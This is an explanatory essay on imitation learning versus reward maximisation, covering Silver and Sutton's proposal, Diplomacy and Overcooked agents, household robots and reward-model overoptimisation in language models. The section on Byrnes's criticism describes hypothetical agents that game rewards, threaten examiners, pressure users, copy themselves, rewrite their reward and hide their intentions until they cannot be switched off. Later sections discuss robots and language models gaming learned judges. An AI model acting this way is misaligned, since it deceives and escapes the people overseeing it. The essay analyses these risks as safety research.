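Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), apply the argument to AI as a whole. They accept that imitation has given language models a wide range of competent skills, but think it probably can't produce superhuman ability in many important areas, because new theorems and technologies aren't in the human data. They suggest that an agent that had learned to think from people 1,000 years ago might have explained physical events in theistic terms, and one from 300 years ago would have used Newtonian mechanics. People got past those ideas by making predictions and running experiments. AlphaProof, their example of an AI system doing something similar, started with about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with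 a proof checker.

Silver and Sutton also object to rewards based on people's opinions of an action formed before anyone has seen its results. If an expert rates a health assistant's advice this way, the assistant can't learn to give advice that is better than the expert realises. They want "grounded" rewards instead, which are signals from the environment that show what the action did. A person's report that a cake was tasty could count, since that person has eaten the cake.

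Outside games, a designer has no equivalent of the rules of Go, though AlphaProof had a proof checker, which is about as reliable as a referee. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning agents never moved from closed problems with precisely defined rewards to open-ended ones. They suggest basing the reward on heart rate, sleep and steps taken for a user who wants to get fitter, and on exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. These are proxies for what the user wants, and pupils can pass exams without learning much.

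Their answer is to let the reward change. A neural network would combine the grounded signals into a reward suited to the user's goal, and feedback such as the user's satisfaction would adjust the combination over time. They call this bi-level optimisation because the agent maximises the current combination at the lower level, while the system looks for a combination that satisfies the user at the upper level. A small amount of human feedback could then direct a large amount of independent learning.

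### Byrnes's criticism

Steven Byrnes, who works on how to give reinforcement learning agents safe motivations, agrees in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that agents of this kind are the likely route to very powerful AI. But he thinks the proposed reward would make them dangerous. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. An agent rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe or threaten the examiner. If the reward also depends on the user's satisfaction, the agent gains by pressuring the user to say they are satisfied.

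Byrnes reads the bi-level proposal as a way to choose weights for perhaps 100 signals. He replies that if every possible set of weights would lead a powerful agent to do harm, a sophisticated way of choosing among them doesn't help. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he adds that such failures will become a serious problem again because programmers write reward functions in code, not natural language. A designer could have a language model read a goal in plain English and score the results, but the agent could then look for errors in the language model's judgement.

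He also worries about agents that have the right reward. Such agents plan with a learned forecast of reward, like AlphaGo Zero's $v$, and the forecast may be wrong in situations unlike those in training. In Go that hardly matters, because the result of the next game corrects the forecast. But if a wrong forecast leads an agent to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its own reward, the correction comes too late.

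Silver and Sutton expected at least the first of these objections. They write that signs of human concern could change the reward of a paperclip-making agent "before paperclip production consumes all of the Earth's resources", much as people revise the targets they set for each other when somebody games those targets. They concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that agents acting alone for long periods leave people fewer chances to step in. Silver said in a podcast that he didn't want to claim to have the answers. Sutton replied to Byrnes on X, and Byrnes answered him there.

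Byrnes agrees that correcting an agent after it misbehaves works today and would fix the CoastRunners boat. He expects it to fail once an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction, because the agent could then hide its intentions until nobody can switch it off. The crux seems to be a condition from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which repeated correction works as long as the machine doesn't change the world faster than people can react. Physical experience takes time, which gives Silver and Sutton one good reason to think that people could keep up. A drug trial can't finish overnight, however clever the agent that designed the drug. But that delay is little protection against an agent that is deceiving people while they wait. Byrnes asserts that every combination of signals is dangerous. His examples are persuasive about each signal alone, but less so about many signals that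 an agent would have to game all at once.

Byrnes also thinks that when a language model trained on human text acts kindly, people can take this as some evidence that it is kind, because it got its habits from people and most people are kind. He sees no such evidence in an agent that learned to be pleasant because that raised its reward. On this view, a model that imitates people picks up some decency that nobody had to write down, and Silver and Sutton's agents would have to get it some other way.

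### Why self-play fails in Diplomacy

Even with a correct objective, a maximiser can do badly if its success depends on what other people expect. This problem doesn't arise in Go, because it is a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In a balanced game of this kind, a player with an optimal strategy can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues show the difference with two small games. In the competitive one, the machine plans for a perfect opponent and chooses a move that guarantees it 3 points. When the person makes a mistake, the machine gets 7. In the cooperative one, both players receive the same payoff, and the machine makes the move that leads to 8 points if its partner also plays perfectly. When the person makes a mistake, both get 1, the worst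 possible result. A program that has only played with copies of itself has not been trained to handle a human partner's mistakes.

Diplomacy is a board game that mixes competition with cooperation. Seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe, and each tries to control 18 of its 34 supply centres. Players write down their orders and reveal them at the same time. A unit may support another player's unit, and winning is almost impossible without such help. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to show through their moves whom they want to work with.

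Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without human data. It was superhuman in a two-player version of the game, France against Austria. In the seven-player game, its success depended on the other agents. One agent based on human data did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, but a single DORA also struggled against six agents based on human data. Each group had apparently settled on its own customs, and neither set of customs was simply better play. The same researchers later pointed out that an agent that learned to communicate entirely by self-play would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

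### Maximising with a penalty for unusual behaviour

One way to combine the two approaches is to train an imitator first and then penalise a maximiser for moving away from it. Let $\tau(a)$ be the probability that a person would take action $a$, as estimated by the imitator, and $Q(a)$ the expected value of the action. Jacob and colleagues have the agent choose a policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

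which is expected value minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from human play. A very large $\lambda$ gives an imitator, and $\lambda = 0$ gives an ordinary maximiser.

The best policy has a simple form. Define

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b \tau(b)\, e^{Q(b)/\lambda}$$

Substituting this into the objective and rearranging gives $\lambda \log Z - \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The agent can't affect the first term. The second is at most zero, and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the agent should take each action with probability proportional to the human probability times $e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$.

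Suppose a player has three possible actions. People usually take the first, which is worth 0, and hardly ever take the third, which is worth 2.

| Action | Value | People | Agent with λ = 1 | Agent with λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0 | 70% | 44.8% | 0.3% |
| Less common | 1 | 29% | 50.5% | 16.3% |
| Rare | 2 | 1% | 4.7% | 83.4% |
| Average value | | 0.31 | 0.60 | 1.83 |

With $\lambda = 1$, the agent multiplies the human probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39 and rescales them to add up to 1. This nearly doubles the average value, and the agent still behaves recognisably like a human. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the multipliers are 1, 148 and about 22,000, so the agent usually takes an action that people choose once in 100 times. Its KL divergence from human play rises from 0.15 to 3.58. In both cases, an action that people never take would keep a probability of zero, however valuable it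 was.

The penalty also gives some protection against mistakes in the values. Suppose the rare action is really worth −2 and the agent has overestimated it. The agent with $\lambda = 1$ then has a true average of 0.41, which is still better than the 0.27 of the people it copied, but the agent with $\lambda = 0.2$ averages −1.51. Developers of language models use the same penalty, partly because the values there come from an unreliable judge.

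In Diplomacy, an action's value depends on what the other six players do, so the program has to apply the formula repeatedly. In each round it simulates everyone's choices, updates the average value of each action, and adjusts each player's policy. It penalises every simulated player for departing from human play.

### Human-regularised agents against programs and people

Adding a search for good moves to a program that imitates people can make it imitate them better. Jacob and colleagues started with a chess program that predicted 53.2% of the moves of players rated 1900 to 1999, although it played hundreds of Elo points worse than they did. When they added a search that stayed close to the program's predictions, it predicted 54.3%. In Go, the same change raised accuracy from 57.8% to 58.5%. At some settings, the programs with search both predicted people better and won more than 90% of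 their games against the programs without it. This is probably because good players look ahead, which the programs without search don't do.

In Diplomacy, an agent with a penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$ predicted people about as accurately as the imitator did and scored 1.4 times as much against imitators. With $\lambda$ reduced to 0.001, the agent scored higher and predicted people better than agents that searched with no penalty. A mild preference for human behaviour therefore seems to have raised the score.

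Most of the same researchers extended the method in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022). They built the penalty into self-play to train two versions of an agent called Diplodocus. The agent models a mixed population, in which some players stick closely to human habits and others play more for points, so $\lambda$ varies instead of being the same for everyone. They tested it against a pool of other programs, and then in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who didn't know which player was the program. An average player would score about 14%.

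| Agent | Training | Score among programs | Score among people | Tournament rank by Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger human penalty | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker human penalty | 29% | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best reply to a human imitator | 18% | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 13% | 32 |

The ranks are among the 43 players, human and machine, who finished at least five games. Three expert players judged the agents' moves without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, and all three picked a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

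The tournament scores have standard errors of 3 or 4 percentage points, so Bakhtin and colleagues don't claim that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or that the tournament alone shows a difference between Diplodocus and BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much less likely to be due to luck. The contractor who ran the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

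No pure imitator played in the tournament, so the evidence against relying on copying alone comes from games between programs. An older imitator scored 6% in the pool that Diplodocus led. In a different pool, Jacob and colleagues' imitator scored 7.9%, while their penalised agent scored 32.9%.

Starting from human play isn't enough if the agent then maximises freely. One agent with the same network architecture as Diplodocus began as an imitator and then trained by self-play without a penalty. It scored 15% among programs, and its play became less and less like people's as training went on. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) uses a fixed copy of human play to prevent the same drift in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Self-taught Hanabi agents have invented signals that no human partner would guess, such as using the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that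 a partner can play the newest card.

Diplodocus is still much closer to a maximiser than to an imitator when it chooses its own moves. After the first turn it uses $\lambda = 0.0001$, so raising an action's expected score by a tenth of a percentage point multiplies its odds by about 22,000, as happened with the rare action in the example. It relies on human data mainly to predict the other players and to judge which positions are good when people are playing them. In the opening, however, it uses a larger $\lambda$, which makes its moves more varied and more like a person's.

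### Cooking with a partner in Overcooked

Diplomacy players are also rivals. Carroll and colleagues tested pure cooperation, using a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks in a shared kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it in a dish. Every soup they serve earns both of them 20 points, and this score measures exactly what the designers want.

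The researchers recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens and trained imitators on the recordings. They then compared agents that had trained only with other agents, an imitator, and a maximiser that had trained with an imitator as its partner. They first tested each agent with a stand-in for a person, which was a separate imitator trained on different recordings. The agents that had trained only with other agents did very well together, but with the stand-in they struggled to match even the plain imitator. The maximiser that had trained with an imitator did best.

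With real people the pattern was the same but weaker. The maximiser that had practised with an imitator did better than the self-trained agents in most kitchens, though the difference was significant in only some of them. It did better even though the imitators were not very good models of people and sometimes got stuck repeating the same action until a hand-written rule made them do something random. But a planning program that trusted the imitator's predictions completely could do much worse than one that had an accurate model of its partner, because it also got stuck.

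Later researchers have mostly tried to give agents more varied partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes an agent that learned several ways of sharing the work. In one kitchen, with 25 users, it narrowly beat the average that people reached with an expert human partner.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that practice with many kinds of imperfect partner also helped agents cook with real people and reduced collisions. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies the kitchens as well as the partners, and tests the agents with programs that imitate people instead of with real people.

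Training with varied partners helps only if they vary in the ways people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) adds tomatoes to the game and considers a person who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes. An agent that had trained with a range of other agents ignored this preference and put onions in the person's tomato soup, which made it worthless. The agent failed because none of its training partners had cared what went into the soup. Its objective wasn't at fault, since it lost points along with the person.

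## Household robots that learn to clean from human demonstrations

A real kitchen has no built-in score like the soup count in Overcooked, so to reward a robot for tidying, a designer would have to write down what "tidy" means. Many objects have no single right place. A towel belongs on the rail unless it needs washing, and a half-full mug beside an open laptop should probably stay where it is. Most people can tidy a room but would struggle to list the rules they follow, so developers mostly ask them to demonstrate.

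The usual method is teleoperation. A person steers the robot's arms remotely while the robot records its camera images and the person's movements. A neural network then learns to predict the movements from the images, which is called behavioural cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that showing a robot what to do is often simple, while designing a reward that produces the same behaviour can be hard. An imitator also doesn't need to explore, which makes training more stable, reduces the experience it needs, and avoids the breakages that random exploration would cause in a kitchen.

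### π0.5 in unfamiliar homes

Physical Intelligence, a company that wants to build a model able to control any robot, announced π0.5 in April 2025. It is a vision-language-action model, which means that it takes in images and a written command and produces movements. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, split the work into two stages. Given the command "clean the bedroom", the model first writes a subtask, such as "pick up the pillow", and then works out the movements for it:

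$$\pi(a, \hat\ell \mid o, \ell) = \pi(\hat\ell \mid o, \ell)\;\pi(a \mid o, \hat\ell)$$

Here $o$ is what the robot observes, $\ell$ the command, $\hat\ell$ the subtask and $a$ the movements.

The most relevant training data came from about 400 hours of wheeled, two-armed robots doing housework in about 100 homes, but it made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from other robots, including some fixed to surfaces in other homes, and from material such as captioned web images. Later in training, people also talked the robot through tasks, choosing each subtask while the model controlled the movements.

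The other sources of training data mattered a good deal. In one test, the robot had to pick out a named object from five in an unfamiliar kitchen and put it away. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) gives success rates of 83% for familiar types of object and 94% for unfamiliar types, such as a funnel and safety goggles. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because some of the familiar objects went in the sink while the unfamiliar ones all went in a drawer. Without the web data, success with unfamiliar types fell to 74%, while success with familiar types hardly changed. Without the data from fixed robots in other homes, success with unfamiliar types fell to 31%. The web data included captions that people had written for pictures, so people who never demonstrated any tidying also helped the robot to recognise unfamiliar objects.

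Black and colleagues also tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data, where it put dishes in the sink, items in drawers and clothes in the laundry basket. They report that it succeeded consistently, based on points they gave for each part of a task. For example, when the robot had four dishes to clear, it got one point for each dish it picked up and another for each dish it put in the sink.

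This scoring system would make a poor reward. A robot that picked up all four dishes and dropped them on the floor would get 4 points out of 8, and one that threw them into the sink might get all 8. But π0.5 never trained on these points, and presumably nobody who recorded a demonstration threw the plates. The recordings showed people handling the dishes carefully, although nobody had written that care into an objective. The same would apply to the vase that the office robot knocks over, if the demonstrators steered around vases.

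π0.5 still makes mistakes. Unfamiliar drawer handles give it trouble, and its arm sometimes hides the spill it is supposed to wipe. It may also open and close a drawer several times while putting things away. That looks like the vacuum cleaner that keeps dumping its dirt, but π0.5 earns nothing for closing drawers. Black and colleagues say that the stage that chooses subtasks is easily distracted. If a designer had paid the robot for each closed drawer, the same behaviour would be gaming, and more demonstrations would be the wrong repair.

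π0.5 is also not quite a pure imitator, because the choice of training examples introduced a crude objective. For the second phase of training, Black and colleagues kept only successful recordings below a certain length, so someone had to decide what counted as success and how slow was too slow.

### Small errors that multiply

Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025), the announcement of a later model, says that demonstrations alone can easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but that getting it to succeed every time is very hard. The explanation, which is an old one, is that the robot's mistakes put it in situations the demonstrators rarely faced. If it reaches slightly too far and knocks over a cup, it has few examples of what to do next, so its next mistake is likely to be bigger.

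Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let a task last $T$ steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and let $J$ be the expected total cost. Let $\epsilon$ be the rate at which the imitator $\pi$ departs from the demonstrator $\pi^*$ in the situations that the demonstrator visits. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

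With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, the extra penalty can be as high as 100² × 0.01 = 100. This is also the maximum penalty for a 100-step task, so the bound does not rule out a 99% accurate robot failing at every step.

This sounds pessimistic, but it can happen. An error rate of 1% over 100 steps means one error per run on average. If the robot always makes that error at the first step, by dropping its only sponge behind the cooker, it wastes the whole run. If each step instead has an independent 1% chance of error, and the first error still ruins everything after it, the robot loses about 37 steps on average. If each error wastes only the step on which it happens, the robot loses one step on average.

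### Asking the demonstrator for corrections

The obvious remedy is to show the robot what to do after it has gone wrong. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this into a method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train an imitator on the demonstrations.
2. Let it act, and record the situations it gets into.
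3. Ask the demonstrator what to do in each of them, and add the answers to the data.
4. Train a new imitator on all the data, and repeat from step 2.

With enough data and enough rounds, one of the resulting policies satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

where $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate that any single policy could achieve on the situations that came up in training. The number $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. The last term doesn't grow with the length of the task. If $u$ is 1 and the error rate is again 1%, the main term is 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1 instead of 100.

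The improvement depends on whether a person could correct the robot's mistakes. If a person could fish out the sponge in a few steps, $u$ is small, but if nobody could, $u$ may be close to 100 and the guarantee is no better than before. The two error rates also measure different things, and being right 99% of the time is probably harder in the messes that a clumsy robot makes than in a skilled person's kitchen.

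### When copying alone is enough

For years, the quadratic bound suggested that copying without corrections was bound to do badly on long tasks. Foster and colleagues show that this isn't always so. The older bound takes the error rate per step as given, while theirs starts from the number of demonstrations, $n$. Their imitator minimises the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the demonstrator's action. Let $H$ be the number of steps and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies that the imitator could learn. Suppose that:

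- the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation;
- one of the policies the imitator could learn matches the demonstrator exactly;
- the imitator uses the same rule at every step, instead of learning a separate one for each.

If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, the imitator's expected shortfall is then at most of the order of

$$\frac{H \log |\Pi|}{n}$$

which grows in proportion to the length of the task. If the imitator learns a separate rule for each step, $H$ becomes $H^2$, with $|\Pi|$ now counting the possible rules for one step. Leaving out constants, if the logarithm divided by $n$ is 0.01 in both cases, a task of 100 steps gives a bound of 1 with a shared rule and 100 with separate ones.

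The shared rule helps because every step of a demonstration teaches the imitator something about the other steps. With enough demonstrations, the imitator is unlikely to depart from the demonstrator at any point in a run, however long. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues adjusted the rewards for task length and found that imitators did no worse on longer tasks.

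People demonstrating household chores are less consistent than the demonstrators in the theory. One person folds a shirt in thirds and another folds it in half, and the same person may do both. Foster and colleagues prove that the quadratic penalty can be unavoidable with inconsistent demonstrators, although it disappears under a condition similar to the one that makes $u$ small. They also prove that corrections can't improve on the log loss without further assumptions about the policies. They still think that plain copying is probably unstable in practice and that corrections probably help, but that current theory is too coarse to explain either effect.

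### What practice added in π\*0.6

In November 2025, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, combined demonstrations with corrections and reinforcement learning in a method called Recap. After learning from demonstrations, the robot attempts the task repeatedly. In some attempts a person watches and takes over when it goes wrong, which is a variant of DAgger. But people can't reliably improve fine details such as speed by interrupting, so the robot also learns from a reward:

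$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step, if the attempt succeeded} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step, if it failed} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

People judge each attempt on several measures of quality, which Amin and colleagues combine into a single verdict of success or failure. The robot has reason both to succeed and to hurry, and the failure penalty $C_{\text{fail}}$ determines how to trade one against the other. Suppose rushing saves 1,000 steps but raises the chance of failure by 5 percentage points. If $C_{\text{fail}}$ is 10,000, rushing gains about 500 points on average, and if it is 40,000, rushing loses about 1,000.

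The robot can't tell from one verdict at the end of a long attempt which movements were good. A second network, the value function, therefore learns to predict the remaining reward from the camera images, much as AlphaGo Zero's network predicts the winner. Suppose it predicts −2,000 when the robot picks up a shirt, meaning about 2,000 steps to go, and −1,900 after another 50 steps. The robot has taken 50 steps and made 100 steps' worth of progress, so its advantage is −50 − 1,900 + 2,000 = 50. If it had crumpled the shirt during those 50 steps and the prediction had dropped to −2,100, the advantage would be −150.

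Recap then labels each action "positive" or "negative", according to whether its advantage is above a threshold. It labels people's corrections positive without checking. The robot trains on everything, including the bad actions, and learns to predict which action goes with which label. At work, it gets the instruction "Advantage: positive". In effect, it follows the policy

$$\hat\pi(a \mid o) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid \text{positive}, o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)}\right)^{\beta}$$

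where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the mixture of human and robot behaviour in the data, and $\beta$ is normally 1.

Suppose that 20% of the grasps in the data are of the shirt's collar and 80% are of its sleeve, and that 80% of the collar grasps but 30% of the sleeve grasps have a positive label. Positive collar grasps then make up 16% of the data and positive sleeve grasps 24%, so the new policy grasps the collar 16/40 = 40% of the time. With $\beta = 2$, it would grasp the collar 64% of the time. A grasp that neither a person nor an earlier version of the robot had ever tried would still have zero probability, like an action that people never take in the Diplomacy formula. π\*0.6 is therefore a cautious maximiser, and Amin and colleagues list its limited exploration among its weaknesses.

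The table compares the final model with the same model before it practised on the task.

| Task | Time limit | Successes per hour | Success rate after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | Up about 50% | Above 90% |
| Fold a button-up shirt | 500 seconds | More than doubled | Below 90%, with failures roughly halved |
| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | More than doubled | Above 90%, with failures roughly halved |
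| Fold, label and stack a box | 600 seconds | Doubled | About 90% for folding and for labelling |

The robot achieved the T-shirt result through practice and reward alone, without corrections, in two rounds of 300 attempts. With boxes, successes per hour fell after the first round, then doubled after the second. Amin and colleagues also had the robot make espresso for 13 hours and fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours.

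In these tasks, demonstrations seem to teach the robot most of what the designers want, and the reward makes it faster and more reliable. After good demonstrations, the robot folded T-shirts reliably but slowly. To speed it up, Amin and colleagues raised the threshold so that only about 10% of the data counted as positive, compared with about 40% for most tasks. Reward can also correct a specific mistake. In a test where the robot often left the collar face down, two rounds of 600 attempts raised its success rate to 97%, with no new demonstrations or corrections.

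The reward is very short, and it accounts for scratches on the table, noise or the cup next to the machine only if the people judging an attempt do. The robot's care about these things comes from the demonstrations, and a much stronger optimiser might abandon it to save time. The tasks also have fairly clear endings. People can agree more easily on whether a box is folded than on whether a bedroom is tidy, so the results don't show that the same reward would work for tidying.

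A robot could also game a learned value function. If the function overrated shirts that look flat from above but are crumpled underneath, the robot would get positive labels for hiding creases. People's verdicts at the end of each attempt should correct the value function in the next round, provided they check the underside of the shirt. Amin and colleagues suggest automating more of the human work, including the feedback. That would make practice cheaper, but an automatic judge using the same cameras could miss the same creases.

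### Household robots in late 2026

Physical Intelligence has continued to combine the two approaches. Its *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning for steps that are hard to learn from demonstrations alone, such as lining up a screwdriver with a tiny screw. The company's *π0.7* (2026), from April, describes a general model that performs as well as specialised ones on a wide range of tasks. The model can also recombine skills, such as folding laundry with a robot for which nobody had recorded any laundry folding. In October, the company opened its latest models to outside developers, who can train them further on their own data (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026).

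Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that Figure's humanoid robots, running its Helix 2.5 model, completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. A version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9%, which suggests that most of the robots' ability to cope with a new home came from learning from that data.

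Figure counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task, so its 56% success rate can't be compared directly with scores that give credit for each part. A robot that got each of four independent steps right 87% of the time would finish only 57% of its tasks. The stricter measure is probably better for a household, since someone has to finish whatever the robot leaves half done.

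Companies are already trying to sell robot housecleaning. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) describes a San Francisco company betting that humanoid robots can clean cluttered, unpredictable homes. Experts quoted in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* expect wider adoption to take years.

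## Language models trained to please a learned judge

There is no check for a good summary or sound advice as simple as checking whether a robot has folded a box, so developers train language models to score well with a reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 this way to produce InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

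The training has three stages. In the first two, the model learns to imitate, first by predicting text that people have written and then by copying good answers to requests. In the third, reinforcement learning turns it into a maximiser of the score from a reward model.

### Two stages of imitation

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns from a huge collection of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. This is behavioural cloning, with the text so far as the situation and the writer's next token as the action. For a text with tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots$, the model minimises

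$$-\sum_t \log \pi(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

and does best on average if it gives each token the probability with which people would write it. It picks up facts because they help it to predict, and it picks up common mistakes for the same reason.

The second stage, supervised fine-tuning, keeps this objective but uses a smaller set of good answers. For ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), these answers come from people or from existing models, so the model may be learning to imitate another model.

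Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give three reasons why imitation falls short of what people want. Imitation rewards the model for reproducing bad examples as well as good ones. The model's own output can lead it into situations unlike those in its training, as happens to household robots. And the objective doesn't distinguish serious errors from trivial ones. Suppose a person's summary says a bicycle ride takes "30" minutes. One model assigns 50% probability each to "30" and "thirty", and another assigns 50% each to "30" and "90". Both have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, although only the second is likely to mislead anyone.

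### A reward learned from comparisons

Stiennon's team wanted a model that wrote short summaries of Reddit posts. They showed people a post with two summaries and asked which was better, and they trained a reward model on the answers. If $r(x, y)$ is the score for summary $y$ of post $x$, $y_w$ is the summary that the person preferred and $y_l$ is the other one, the reward model minimises the average of

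$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If one summary scores 1 point higher than the other, the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer it. The loss is 0.31 if the person prefers that summary and 1.31 if they prefer the other. The loss depends only on the difference in scores, so adding 100 points to every score would not change it.

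A language model then wrote summaries, received a score for each complete one, and learned to write higher-scoring ones. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitator ten times its size. As in Go, the maximiser surpassed the people whose examples it first learned from.

Part of the improvement came from the trained models writing longer summaries. Length explained about a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter version's lead over an imitator of the same size. After a correction for length, people still preferred that version's summaries to the Reddit users' about 65% of the time.

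The reward model's score was still a proxy for summary quality, even though it was learned rather than written by hand. It predicted the choices of hired labellers, who might not want what the researchers wanted. In an earlier project, models had learned to write summaries that the labellers rated highly but the researchers thought were fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their labellers carefully, until they agreed with researchers 77% of the time. Researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so the labels probably couldn't have been much better.

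Maximising the score without limit is unsafe even with careful labelling. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) cites Stiennon's study for the finding that a model trained too hard on a learned reward eventually writes nonsense.

### How the true score rises and falls

Measuring this decline precisely would take an enormous number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" judge. They trained smaller proxy judges, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised language models against the proxies and used the gold judge to check whether the answers were really improving.

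They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the imitator writes $n$ answers and the proxy judge picks one. Best-of-$n$ doesn't change the imitator, but choosing among its answers still changes the distribution of what comes out. To find the KL divergence, rank all possible answers by proxy score on a scale $u$ from 0 to 1. An ordinary answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, while the best of $n$ has density $n u^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the chosen answers gives

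$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For the best of 16 answers, this is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.83.

With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores closely followed two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the judge. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. The table shows the first curve with made-up values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$.

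| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.83 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 60,000 answers is worse here than choosing from 16. Whatever the coefficients, the best-of-$n$ curve returns to zero at twice the distance at which it peaks, and the reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times its own peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is much better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards.

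Larger proxy judges had a smaller $\beta$, so the decline was weaker. Training the judges on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 they did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. That is mildly reassuring after the traffic simulations, where larger networks did more damage, but the researchers compared only two sizes of language model.

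They think the main cause of the decline is extremal Goodhart, because the optimised answers become unlike those the judge was trained on. Noise alone would normally slow the rise in the gold score without reversing it. One remedy is to collect fresh comparisons of the model's latest answers and retrain the judge on them. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances covered in each round add up to $d$, splitting the training into $k$ equal rounds raises the final gold score by $\beta d \ln k$.

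One of the test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 1,000 was a tornado, which the proxy judge scored much higher than the sponge but the gold judge scored at −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, so the gold judge was also wrong, because it scored a pothole above a sponge. One riddle proves little, but the gold judge is only a stand-in for people, and the experiments can't detect errors it shares with the proxies.

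### How far to optimise with a given amount of data

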